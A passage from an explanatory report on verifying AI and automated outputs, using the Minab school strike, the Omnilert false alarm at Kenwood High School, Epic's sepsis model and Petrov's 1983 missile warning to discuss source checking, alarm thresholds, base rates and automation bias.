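That percentage is easy to overinterpret. Surface quality and grounding had a correlation of 0.54, so better-looking answers were also better grounded on average. If the researchers divided high from low at the median of each set of scores, that correlation alone would put roughly 16% of answers in this group. The raters also disagreed a lot about grounding. Their agreement was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nias and colleagues attribute this to real ambiguity in the answers, which may be right, but the scores are still noisy. The raters judged only how clearly an answer displayed its basis, not whether the basis was true,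 so an answer with an invented citation could have scored well. The study is decent evidence that polish is an unreliable sign of grounding, but it doesn't show how many of the answers were unfounded.

### The Minab school strike

Sometimes a system reports accurately what its source says, but the source is out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). American reports usually put the number of children at about 120.

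The site had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were gone, the walls were blue and pink, the building had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, still coded the building as a military target in the data it passed to US Central Command, where officers used the data to set the coordinates for the strike.

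Reports differ on how the building was previously classified. The Decoder describes it as a naval facility, while Newser cites people familiar with the operation who said "factory" and thought somebody might have confused the building with a nearby arms depot.

An analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder, citing the LA Times, reports that the analyst recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The problem extended beyond Iran, and some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s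 was 10 or 20 years old.

The imagery behind the strike on the Iranian school was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The building should already have looked like a school by then. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that describes a 2018 satellite image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both dates are right, old imagery can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody compared the image with the classification, or somebody did and missed the signs of a school.

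There were several chances to catch the mistake. Intelligence officers are supposed to verify the DIA's data with newer imagery when it is old, The New York Times reports, and investigators didn't yet know why nobody had. A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that a target may stay in the database without another review until someone considers striking it. Three of CNN's sources said the targeting platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In Erfan's summary, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no official with that job reviewed the site.

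The reports mainly blame stale databases and the failure to check them, and do not establish that AI chose this target. Officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* went further and declared the early speculation about AI wrong. People had understandably suspected AI because Central Command was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system with Anthropic's Claude model built in. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its most important targets.

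Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, suggests that verdict is too simple. It lists overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with old intelligence and the staff cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it didn't. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. None of this shows that AI selected the school, but if the account is right, AI contributed to the disaster because people checked less when they thought the software was checking.

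This is hard to reconcile with the alerts that CNN's sources describe, unless the alerts were in a different program or warned only about the age of the data. The public could not resolve this when Bloomberg reported, because the Pentagon had still not released its investigation. The DIA normally also reviews all the imagery and other intelligence after such a strike, but nobody had ordered that review by early July, according to CNN. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

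An analyst who cited the target database as showing a military building would have cited it correctly, and anyone who checked the database would have found the entry. The same thing happened without AI in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps to locate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade. The building it chose was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

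The repeated reviews of the Minab site might even have made things worse, because if a database shows only a "last reviewed" date, every review that changes nothing makes an old classification look current. A more useful provenance record would give separate dates for the observation of the site, its entry in the database, and its last comparison with new evidence.

### A procedure for checking a report

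These five steps work for most written outputs that name their sources:

1. Open the source. A title or a summary isn't enough, and neither is the system's paraphrase.
2. Date it. Find out when somebody gathered the information, which may be long before they published or last saved it, and ask what could have changed since.
3. Confirm that it supports the claim, including the quantities, the names and words such as "still" or "all".
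4. Look for what would contradict it. Ask where the evidence would be if the claim were false, and look there.
5. Trace each source back to whoever observed the thing. If two sources lead to the same observer, count them once.

News coverage of Minab shows how headlines can change a finding. Erfan's headline is about the Pentagon blaming AI, and the title of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's AI. Both articles summarise the same Bloomberg investigation, so the French article doesn't independently confirm Erfan's, despite coming from another country. Both headlines also present one of several contributing causes as the cause.

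The 2019 note has even more apparent support, but it may all come from a single newsroom. The note appears in a letter to the Pentagon from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), but the senators were only repeating press reports. The Decoder credits the LA Times with the story, and Erfan credits Bloomberg. The Decoder also mentions that the DIA gave its response to Bloomberg, which suggests that the LA Times may have been running a Bloomberg story. The note may well be real, but the senators' letter doesn't make that more likely.

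The whole procedure is easier to follow on a small case. Suppose a benefits office receives this from its system:

> Ms Hall works full time at a bakery while claiming unemployment benefit. The bakery's website lists her among its staff, payroll records show wages of £410 a week, and two separate tip-offs confirm that she still works there. Confidence: 0.94.

The investigator goes through the steps and finds:

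| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| Open the sources | The web page, the payroll file and both tip-offs exist |
| Date them | The web page does list her, but nobody has updated it for 14 months, and she began claiming eight months ago |
| Confirm support | The payroll file contains one payment of £410, from nine months ago, and nothing about a weekly wage |
| Look for contrary evidence | The tax office has a notice from the bakery that she left nine months ago |
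| Trace the origins | The second informant had only read the first one's post in a neighbourhood group |

The remaining evidence shows only that Ms Hall worked at a bakery until nine months ago, which is not an offence, and there is nothing yet to accuse her of. She could still be working there for cash, so the investigator might ask the first informant when they last saw her behind the counter.

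The payroll claim was the easiest to catch, because the file doesn't contain what the system attributed to it. A program that compared each sentence with its source would probably have flagged it. The same program would have passed the sentence about the website, which is accurate but doesn't show whether she works there today.

People are most likely to skip the search for contrary evidence, since the output doesn't list any. It helps to decide where to look before reading the supporting sources too closely. If Ms Hall had left her job, the tax office should know. If a military building had become a school, a public map might show it. Some targeting experts have proposed checking automatically against services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder.

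### Checking when there are too many outputs

If a case like Ms Hall's takes half an hour to check, an office with 2,000 such reports a month needs 1,000 hours to check them all. That is full-time work for about seven investigators, more than most offices have.

Checking a random sample takes much less time than checking every report. The office might check 200 reports in 100 hours and find that 30 of them make a serious claim that their sources don't support. Its best estimate would then be that 15% of all reports have this problem, though the true figure is probably between 10% and 20%. Finding no such reports in the sample would be encouraging, but the true rate could still be about 1.5%, or 30 reports a month.

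Checking a sample of reports measures how bad they are overall, but it doesn't fix the ones nobody checked. If one target in a list of 1,000 is a school, a random check of 100 targets has a 10% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a poor safeguard for accusations and irreversible actions, so someone has to check every one.

For the rest, a program can screen every report and pass the doubtful ones to a person. It might test whether each quotation appears in its source, any source is older than a set limit, or two sources contain the same text. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 reports are bad, and the program flags 240 of them along with 85 good ones. Staff can check those 325 reports in about 163 hours instead of the 1,000 needed for all of them. The other 60 bad reports get through, making up 3.6% of those the program passed. The office will never learn about them unless it checks a random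 sample of the passed reports. Sampling is especially important if the screening program is a language model, because different models can make the same mistakes, as Ding found with GPT and Claude.

Some of the checking can happen before anyone is in a hurry. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. At half an hour each, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which is too much for a small team overnight but about three working weeks for four people. The senators' letter points out that the administration spent weeks planning the war, and the classification of the Minab building had been out of date for much longer. Commanders may have settled the final list only in the last few days, but the agency could have rechecked the older entries at any time.

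If CNN's sources are right that people ignored the alerts, a date limit also has to do more than produce a warning. The software could refuse to release an old target until an analyst attaches a recent image and records what it shows. Under enough pressure, some analysts would attach any recent image and copy the old description, so the random sample should include targets that analysts have just re-verified.

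## Setting alarm thresholds and deciding who acts

Checking a report like the one about Ms Hall takes half an hour, but a school that receives a gun alert may have two minutes, so someone has to decide beforehand which scores should set off an alarm and what people should do when one arrives. The decision threshold is the score above which an output triggers an action. Lowering it catches more real events but also causes more false alarms. When the event is very rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is excellent.

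### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose one in every 100,000 scenes that a school's cameras record contains a real gun. This is the base rate, meaning how common the event is among all the cases examined. Suppose also that the software detects 99% of the guns and raises an alarm on 0.1% of the harmless scenes. Ten million scenes then give roughly these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
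|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No gun | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms are real, so the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, is about 1%. The software classifies 99.9% of the scenes correctly, so a vendor could honestly advertise that figure to a school where 99% of the alarms will be false.

People also use "false alarm rate" to mean either the share of harmless scenes that cause an alarm, here 0.1%, or the share of alarms that are false, here 99%. A buyer should ask for both figures and for the number of alarms to expect each week.

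Better detection would barely raise the positive predictive value, which would still be about 1% if the software found all 100 guns. Cutting false alarms to 0.01% of harmless scenes would raise it to 9%.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many scenes the system checks. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, connected a gun detection system called Omnilert to more than 7,000 cameras, according to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*. At one scene a minute each, the cameras would produce about ten million scenes a day, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 false alarms a day. The district received thousands of alerts in two years, so the real rate must be far lower. Even so, fewer than 1% of the alerts required a call to the police, according to a state investigation reported by The Baltimore Banner.

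### What a second check adds

The effect of a second check is easiest to calculate in odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{gun})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no gun})}$$

Before the alarm, the odds of a gun are 1 to 99,999. An alarm is 0.99/0.001 = 990 times as likely when there is a gun as when there isn't, so the odds become about 1 to 101.

Suppose a guard checks every alarm through a different camera and confirms 95% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones. The ratio of those rates is 47.5, so the odds that a confirmed alarm is real rise to 47.5 to 101, a probability of about 32%. In the ten million scenes, the guard confirms 94 of the 99 real alarms and 200 of the 10,000 false ones. A third check, as good as the guard's and independent of the other two, would raise the probability to 96%, but the three checks together would miss 11 of the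 100 guns.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the guard's mistakes are independent of the software's. A guard who looks at the same blurred frame, in which an umbrella handle looks exactly like a gun barrel, may confirm the false alarm as readily as a real one. In that case, the probability stays at 1% after the check.

Even a small overlap between the frames that fool the system and those that fool the guard can sharply lower the positive predictive value. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms come from frames that fool the guard 95% of the time, and the guard still wrongly confirms only 2% of the rest. The guard then confirms about 1,130 false alarms instead of 200, and the positive predictive value falls from 32% to under 8%.

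A second camera angle or a teacher in the corridor is therefore usually more useful than a second opinion on the same picture. If testers measure the guard's 2% using ordinary harmless scenes, the figure will look too good, because in practice the only harmless scenes the guard sees are those the software has already misclassified.

### Where to set the threshold

Let p be the probability that a gun is real, and let C_F be the cost of responding to a false alarm. C_M is the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm if there is a gun and nobody responds. On average, responding costs (1−p)C_F and not responding costs pC_M, so responding is better when

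$$(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers comes from the same algebra, with a wrong answer in place of a false alarm.

Different responses have different thresholds, because some do much more harm than others when there is no gun. If a miss costs 10,000 units, the thresholds might be as follows (the costs are invented):

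| Response | Cost if there is no gun | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looks at the picture | 1 | 0.01% |
| A member of staff walks over | 50 | 0.5% |
| Armed police come | 2,500 | 20% |

With these costs, an alarm that is real 1% of the time justifies looking at the picture and sending a staff member, but not armed police. If the guard then confirms the alarm on another camera, the probability rises to 32%, which justifies calling the police as well.

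Any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed gun and the harm of a false alarm, even though nobody can seriously measure a child's death in units. A school that calls armed police at a 1% chance of a gun is treating a missed gun as 99 times as bad as a needless armed response. Officials and parents can argue about that ratio more usefully than about a software setting. Students should probably have a say too, since officials get most of the blame for a miss, while students face the police after a false alarm.

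Gun detection systems do miss weapons. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed another student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* describes a lawsuit alleging that the system failed to detect the handgun before the shooting began. No court has established this. Matthews adds that the lawsuit accuses Omnilert of not adequately disclosing limits related to camera placement, lighting and distance. If those limits were the cause, a lower threshold might not have helped, because the software can't assign a score to a gun that isn't visible on camera.

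### How an overconfident score breaks the rule

The formula requires the true probability, and a raw confidence score may be far from it. Suppose the software gives 1,000 alerts a score of 0.90, but only ten are real. Since 0.90 is above the 20% threshold, the school calls armed police every time. Using the costs above, the 990 false alarms cost 2,475,000 units, while ignoring every alert would have cost 100,000.

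Raising the threshold to 0.95 would help only if alerts with higher scores were real more often. The school needs to run the calibration test in its own buildings to find out how often alerts that score 0.90 are real.

A score can become overconfident when the base rate changes, even if the software recognises guns as well as it did in testing. Vendors need plenty of guns to test on, so half the pictures in a test set might contain one. A score of 0.90 could be perfectly calibrated on that set, where it means odds of 9 to 1. Since the set is evenly split, pictures with a gun must get that score nine times as often as pictures without one. In the school, the odds start at 1 to 99,999, and the same score raises them to only 9 to 99,999, a probability of less than 0.01%.

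### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert's software flagged one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, as possibly holding a gun. He was holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's own monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

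| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports it to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

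Allen told WMAR, a local television station, that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. The students' lawsuit alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four.

The human check worked and the alert was quickly cancelled, but fifteen people had received it, five in the school system and ten in the police department, and some of them still acted on it. Under the district's procedure, trained safety staff were to validate or cancel each alert, while principals and others received it only for awareness. The principal opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation text. The principal told investigators about trying to reach the safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after police said they had cleared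 the grounds.

The description also changed as it was passed on. "A suspicious person with a weapon" sounds like something a witness saw. It leaves out that software raised the alarm and that three people had already rejected it, much as the standard report format hid the chatbot's part in the Chinese ship affair.

Omnilert and the inspector general gave different accounts of what triggered the alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, but declined to share the image, citing the company's privacy policy. Allen, who said police had shown it to him, thought "it looked like a bag of chips". The inspector general wrote that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand and had not detected the chip bag as a threat. Matthews describes the finding as a combination of hand movement,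 position and reflections, which brings the two accounts closer together. The difference matters in practice because a school can improve its lighting but can't stop students from holding things near their hips.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race. Allen, who is Black, and his family had reason to want stronger evidence, because software that never receives race as an input can still raise more false alarms about one group, for instance if it recognises objects less accurately against darker skin. Counting false alarms by group would show whether this happens.

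The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The students allege unlawful stops and searches by the police and negligence by Omnilert. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The complaint, as quoted in Griffith (2026), *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The officials did have a protocol, since somebody cancelled the alert under it, but it evidently didn't bind everyone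 who could call the police.

The lawsuit also alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% required police, which is slightly different because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. Combined with the inspector general's figure, this suggests that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's detections led to a justified call to the police.

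According to the complaint, the software gave the bag a 90% probability of being a gun. If that score was calibrated, fewer than about one in 90 forwarded alerts can have scored that high. Otherwise, more than 1% of forwarded alerts would have been guns. This limit is approximate because some real guns, such as one on a police officer's belt, don't require a call. The district could check whether its alerts stay under the limit by counting the high-scoring ones.

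To hold Omnilert liable, the students' lawyers will have to prove a direct link between its product and the harm, law professor Michele Gilman explains in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026). The cancellation makes this harder because the company can argue that people caused the harm after the false alarm was over. Gilman thinks those people's actions "don't necessarily erase" Omnilert's negligence. Omnilert has apologised for the students' fear and is reviewing the lawsuit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). The company earlier maintained that its process had worked as intended.

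### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have far more real events to learn from, because sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is common among their patients. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, supplies a model that repeatedly scores patients' risk of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

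At the threshold the researchers tested, Epic's model raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as hospitals should before using it. Choosing another threshold would have changed the balance between misses and false alarms, but not the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

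Of the patients for whom the Epic model in Michigan raised an alert, 12% had sepsis. If missing sepsis is 50 times as bad as examining a patient needlessly, a nurse should examine anyone whose risk is above about 2%. But around 5% of the patients without an alert had sepsis too, so the nurse should examine everybody. An alert can improve a decision only if the threshold for acting lies between the risk with an alert and the risk without one. The model's alerts could therefore help only with responses worth making at a risk of 12% but not at 5%.

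The timing of the alerts made them even less useful. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on about 77,000 stays at the same hospital. When they used scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

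The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect what doctors already think. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests, those orders go into the record and the score rises. The doctor may then take the alert as confirmation, even though it comes partly from their own suspicion.

Epic has since changed the model. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use. These changes address the right problems. Both Michigan studies used patients from before the changes, so their figures don't describe the newer version. A hospital that uses it can repeat the test on its own records, counting only the scores from before anyone ordered a culture or gave antibiotics.

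### The 1983 missile warning

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and later reported four more. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the system had displayed the reliability of the alert as "highest".

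He was recalling this after 30 years, but if he remembered correctly, nobody could know how often a "highest" alert would correctly indicate an attack, because the United States had never launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union. The system was also new, and people had questioned its reliability before.

Petrov judged that the alarm was false. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. Ground radar had not confirmed the launch either, but this meant little at first because the radar couldn't detect missiles beyond the horizon. The lack of a radar detection became evidence only once real missiles would have come into range.

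The four later warnings came from the same satellite system as the first, so they did not independently confirm it. Investigators found that a rare alignment of sunlight on high clouds with the satellites' orbits had caused all five. Engineers later corrected the problem by checking the data against readings from a satellite in a different orbit.

Petrov told the BBC that he had never been sure, and later put the odds at about 50-50. The threshold formula suggests that he was still right to wait. Launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Failing to retaliate against a real attack also does harm, but much less, because retaliation can't save the people the first missiles kill. The threshold for launching is therefore close to certainty. Military planners would object that waiting may lose the chance to retaliate, and that a country known to hesitate is easier to attack.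 Those are reasons to build weapons that can survive a first strike, so that nobody has to decide in minutes.

It isn't certain that he prevented a war, since Soviet leaders would have decided whether to launch, and they might also have doubted the warning. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about the warning before it proved false.

Independent confirmation may be harder to recognise today. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that errors from one AI model could spread through connected military systems. An officer might then see the same error on several screens and mistake it for independent confirmation. Shanahan, the retired general who criticised the unverified report about the Chinese ship, found no evidence that any country intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But he thinks AI in ordinary intelligence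 work could influence nuclear decisions without leaders knowing, and he wants analysts to disclose when they use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

### Who may cancel an alarm, and what happens until someone does

At Kenwood, people without the authority to cancel the alert could also call the police about it. An organisation should name the few people who may confirm or cancel an alert, keep one of them on duty whenever the system is running, and give everyone else a phone number that reaches that person. People who receive alerts only for awareness may not need them. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts.

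A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, including people who got it from someone else. A second text message can't reliably do this. If the alert is a link to a page that shows its current status, anyone who opens it after the cancellation sees that the alert was cancelled, even when they enlarge the picture. The inspector general similarly recommended that staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone views alerts in the same format.

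That still doesn't deal with screenshots, and the complaint alleges that a screenshot is what the principal sent. Once the police are involved, the district loses control over the notifications, as the inspector general noted in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The last safeguard therefore has to be where the police send out officers. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that cancellations go automatically into the dispatch system, that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers learn when a call began with an AI alert. This would probably do more than the training that the district promised, because it works even if a principal forgets the training. (The inspector general couldn't confirm the district's claim that it had trained staff before the system went live, because the district supplied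 no attendance logs.)

The lawyers also want designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This makes sense when the only evidence is the picture the reviewers have already rejected. But the rule would be dangerous if it stopped a teacher who sees a gun from calling the police. New evidence should count as a new report, which anyone can make without the reviewers' agreement.

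The right response while a check is pending depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Suppose that one alarm in 100 is real, the costs are those in the table above, and waiting two minutes for the guard's check adds 3,000 units to the harm from a real gun.

| Policy | Total cost of 100 alarms |
|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 10,000 |
| Send armed police at once | 247,500 |
| Wait for the check, then send police if the guard confirms | 8,300 |

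Waiting for the check is the best policy, though only slightly better than ignoring the alarms. If the guard shares a tenth of the software's mistakes, as in the earlier example, the loss from waiting rises to about 31,000 units, and ignoring the alarms becomes better. When most reports are real, sending police at once is better than waiting. If teachers reported seeing a gun 100 times and were right 80 times, the loss would be 50,000 units from sending police at once and about 269,000 from waiting.

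The organisation also has to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. Treating silence as confirmation can send armed officers after someone holding a bag of Doritos, while treating it as cancellation can leave a real gun unreported. An alarm that goes unanswered for a minute or so should go to a second reviewer, and in the meantime staff can take steps that are easy to undo, such as locking an outside door or looking through another camera. A hospital can do the same with an unconfirmed sepsis alert by taking blood for a test while a doctor is on the way.

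## Showing confidence and grounds to the person who decides

A doctor who opens a sepsis alert sees what the designers chose to show, perhaps a percentage, a coloured bar, a list of reasons or the blood results. That choice can change the doctor's decision even when the system's output is the same. At Kenwood High School, the principal enlarged the picture in an alert and then overlooked the text saying the alert had been cancelled.

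### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring real alarms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. A nurse makes an error of commission by treating a patient for sepsis on the system's advice when the chart points to something else. Failing to notice that a patient is getting worse because no alarm went off is an error of omission.

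Experience reduces the influence of wrong suggestions but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

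In the trial of pathologists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting wrong advice did harm in only 0.2% of all observations. This isn't directly comparable with Dratsch's low figures, which cover only the cases with wrong advice, because the advice in the pathology trial was presumably right most of the time. A system that is rarely wrong does little harm overall even when people believe nearly all its mistakes, so a buyer should ask both how often wrong advice does harm across all cases and how people perform when the advice is wrong.

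People can also ignore alarms. If 99 alarms in 100 are false, staff soon learn that ignoring an alarm is almost always right. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes nurses growing tired of sepsis alerts about patients who clearly aren't at risk. The effort of assessing results also matters. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of three radiology departments, two of which stopped using an AI tool's results because assessing them took so much work.

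*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. A bolder display often reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. It is an improvement only if it helps people tell right advice from wrong.

### How people respond to a confidence score

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggested answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that half were right. The label matched the suggestion's correctness on eight puzzles (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and was "medium" on the other five.

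The suggestions raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted, but by only two when it was reversed. Participants also used the advice appropriately more often with fitting labels (47% of cases, compared with 25%). With reversed labels, people who had started with the wrong answer were more likely to reject a correct suggestion than to accept it.

The researchers call the fitting labels well calibrated, but they varied something closer to discrimination. The fitting labels separated right suggestions from wrong ones perfectly, which no real score does. If a system's "high" outputs are right 80% of the time, the label can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead someone one time in five. The 20-point gain is therefore a best case. Everyone also got the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

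Participants rated the suggestions with fitting labels as slightly more useful, at 2.21 on a four-point scale against 2.09. Fregosi and colleagues think people may have sensed when the labels were off. That is possible, but the level of confidence shown mattered much more, with suggestions labelled high confidence averaging 2.48 and those labelled low confidence 1.87. When a vendor surveys users about a system's usefulness, the ratings may mostly reflect how confident the system sounds.

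Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested the effect of showing a percentage in a more realistic setting. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about them. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both or neither.

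*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Performance can fall by more than 100% because the measure appears to be how much more concern participants showed for emergencies than for other patients. Suppose their concern without AI averages 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3. If the gap falls by 100%, they no longer distinguish the two groups, and if it falls by 120%, they worry more about the patients who are fine.

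Participants made mistakes on cases they handled easily without AI. The annotations hardly helped, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away".

If every prediction from this tool were either very accurate (a 60% gain) or very misleading (a 108% loss), the average effect would stay positive until about 36% of predictions were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore approve a tool that regularly led nurses to overlook emergencies.

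### When an explanation helps

Explanations often make people accept more advice without making them better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI model gave its verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time. When the model also gave reasons, participants accepted right verdicts more often (74.6% against 69.9%). They rejected wrong verdicts about as often with reasons as without (37.7% against 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance). Their overall accuracy rose by about three points, mainly because they were readier to accept the model's verdicts and most of those were right.

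Citations can have a similar effect on experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who first answered wrongly adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% of the time without one. But those who first answered correctly resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 92% of the time without one. The physicians judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, so some may have decided that it did because they already found the advice convincing. Still, the result is a reason to keep checking after a source seems to agree.

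An explanation is most useful when it makes checking the output easier than redoing the work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more as its output gets harder to verify.

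Suppose a tenant asks a system whether an 80-page lease has a penalty for leaving early. If it answers yes and quotes clause 14, the tenant can read that clause in a minute instead of reading the whole lease for two hours. If it answers no, it has no clause to quote, and the tenant has to read the whole lease or take the answer on trust. A chart of which words influenced the answer wouldn't help the tenant check it in either case, even if the chart accurately showed how the model worked. Radiologists face the same difference between positive and negative answers. If a system marks a suspected tumour on a scan, the radiologist can check that spot, but if it reports no tumour, the radiologist has to check the whole image.

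Making evidence easy to open seems to get people to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents that opened on the same page. Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, 10% to 28% of people clicked.

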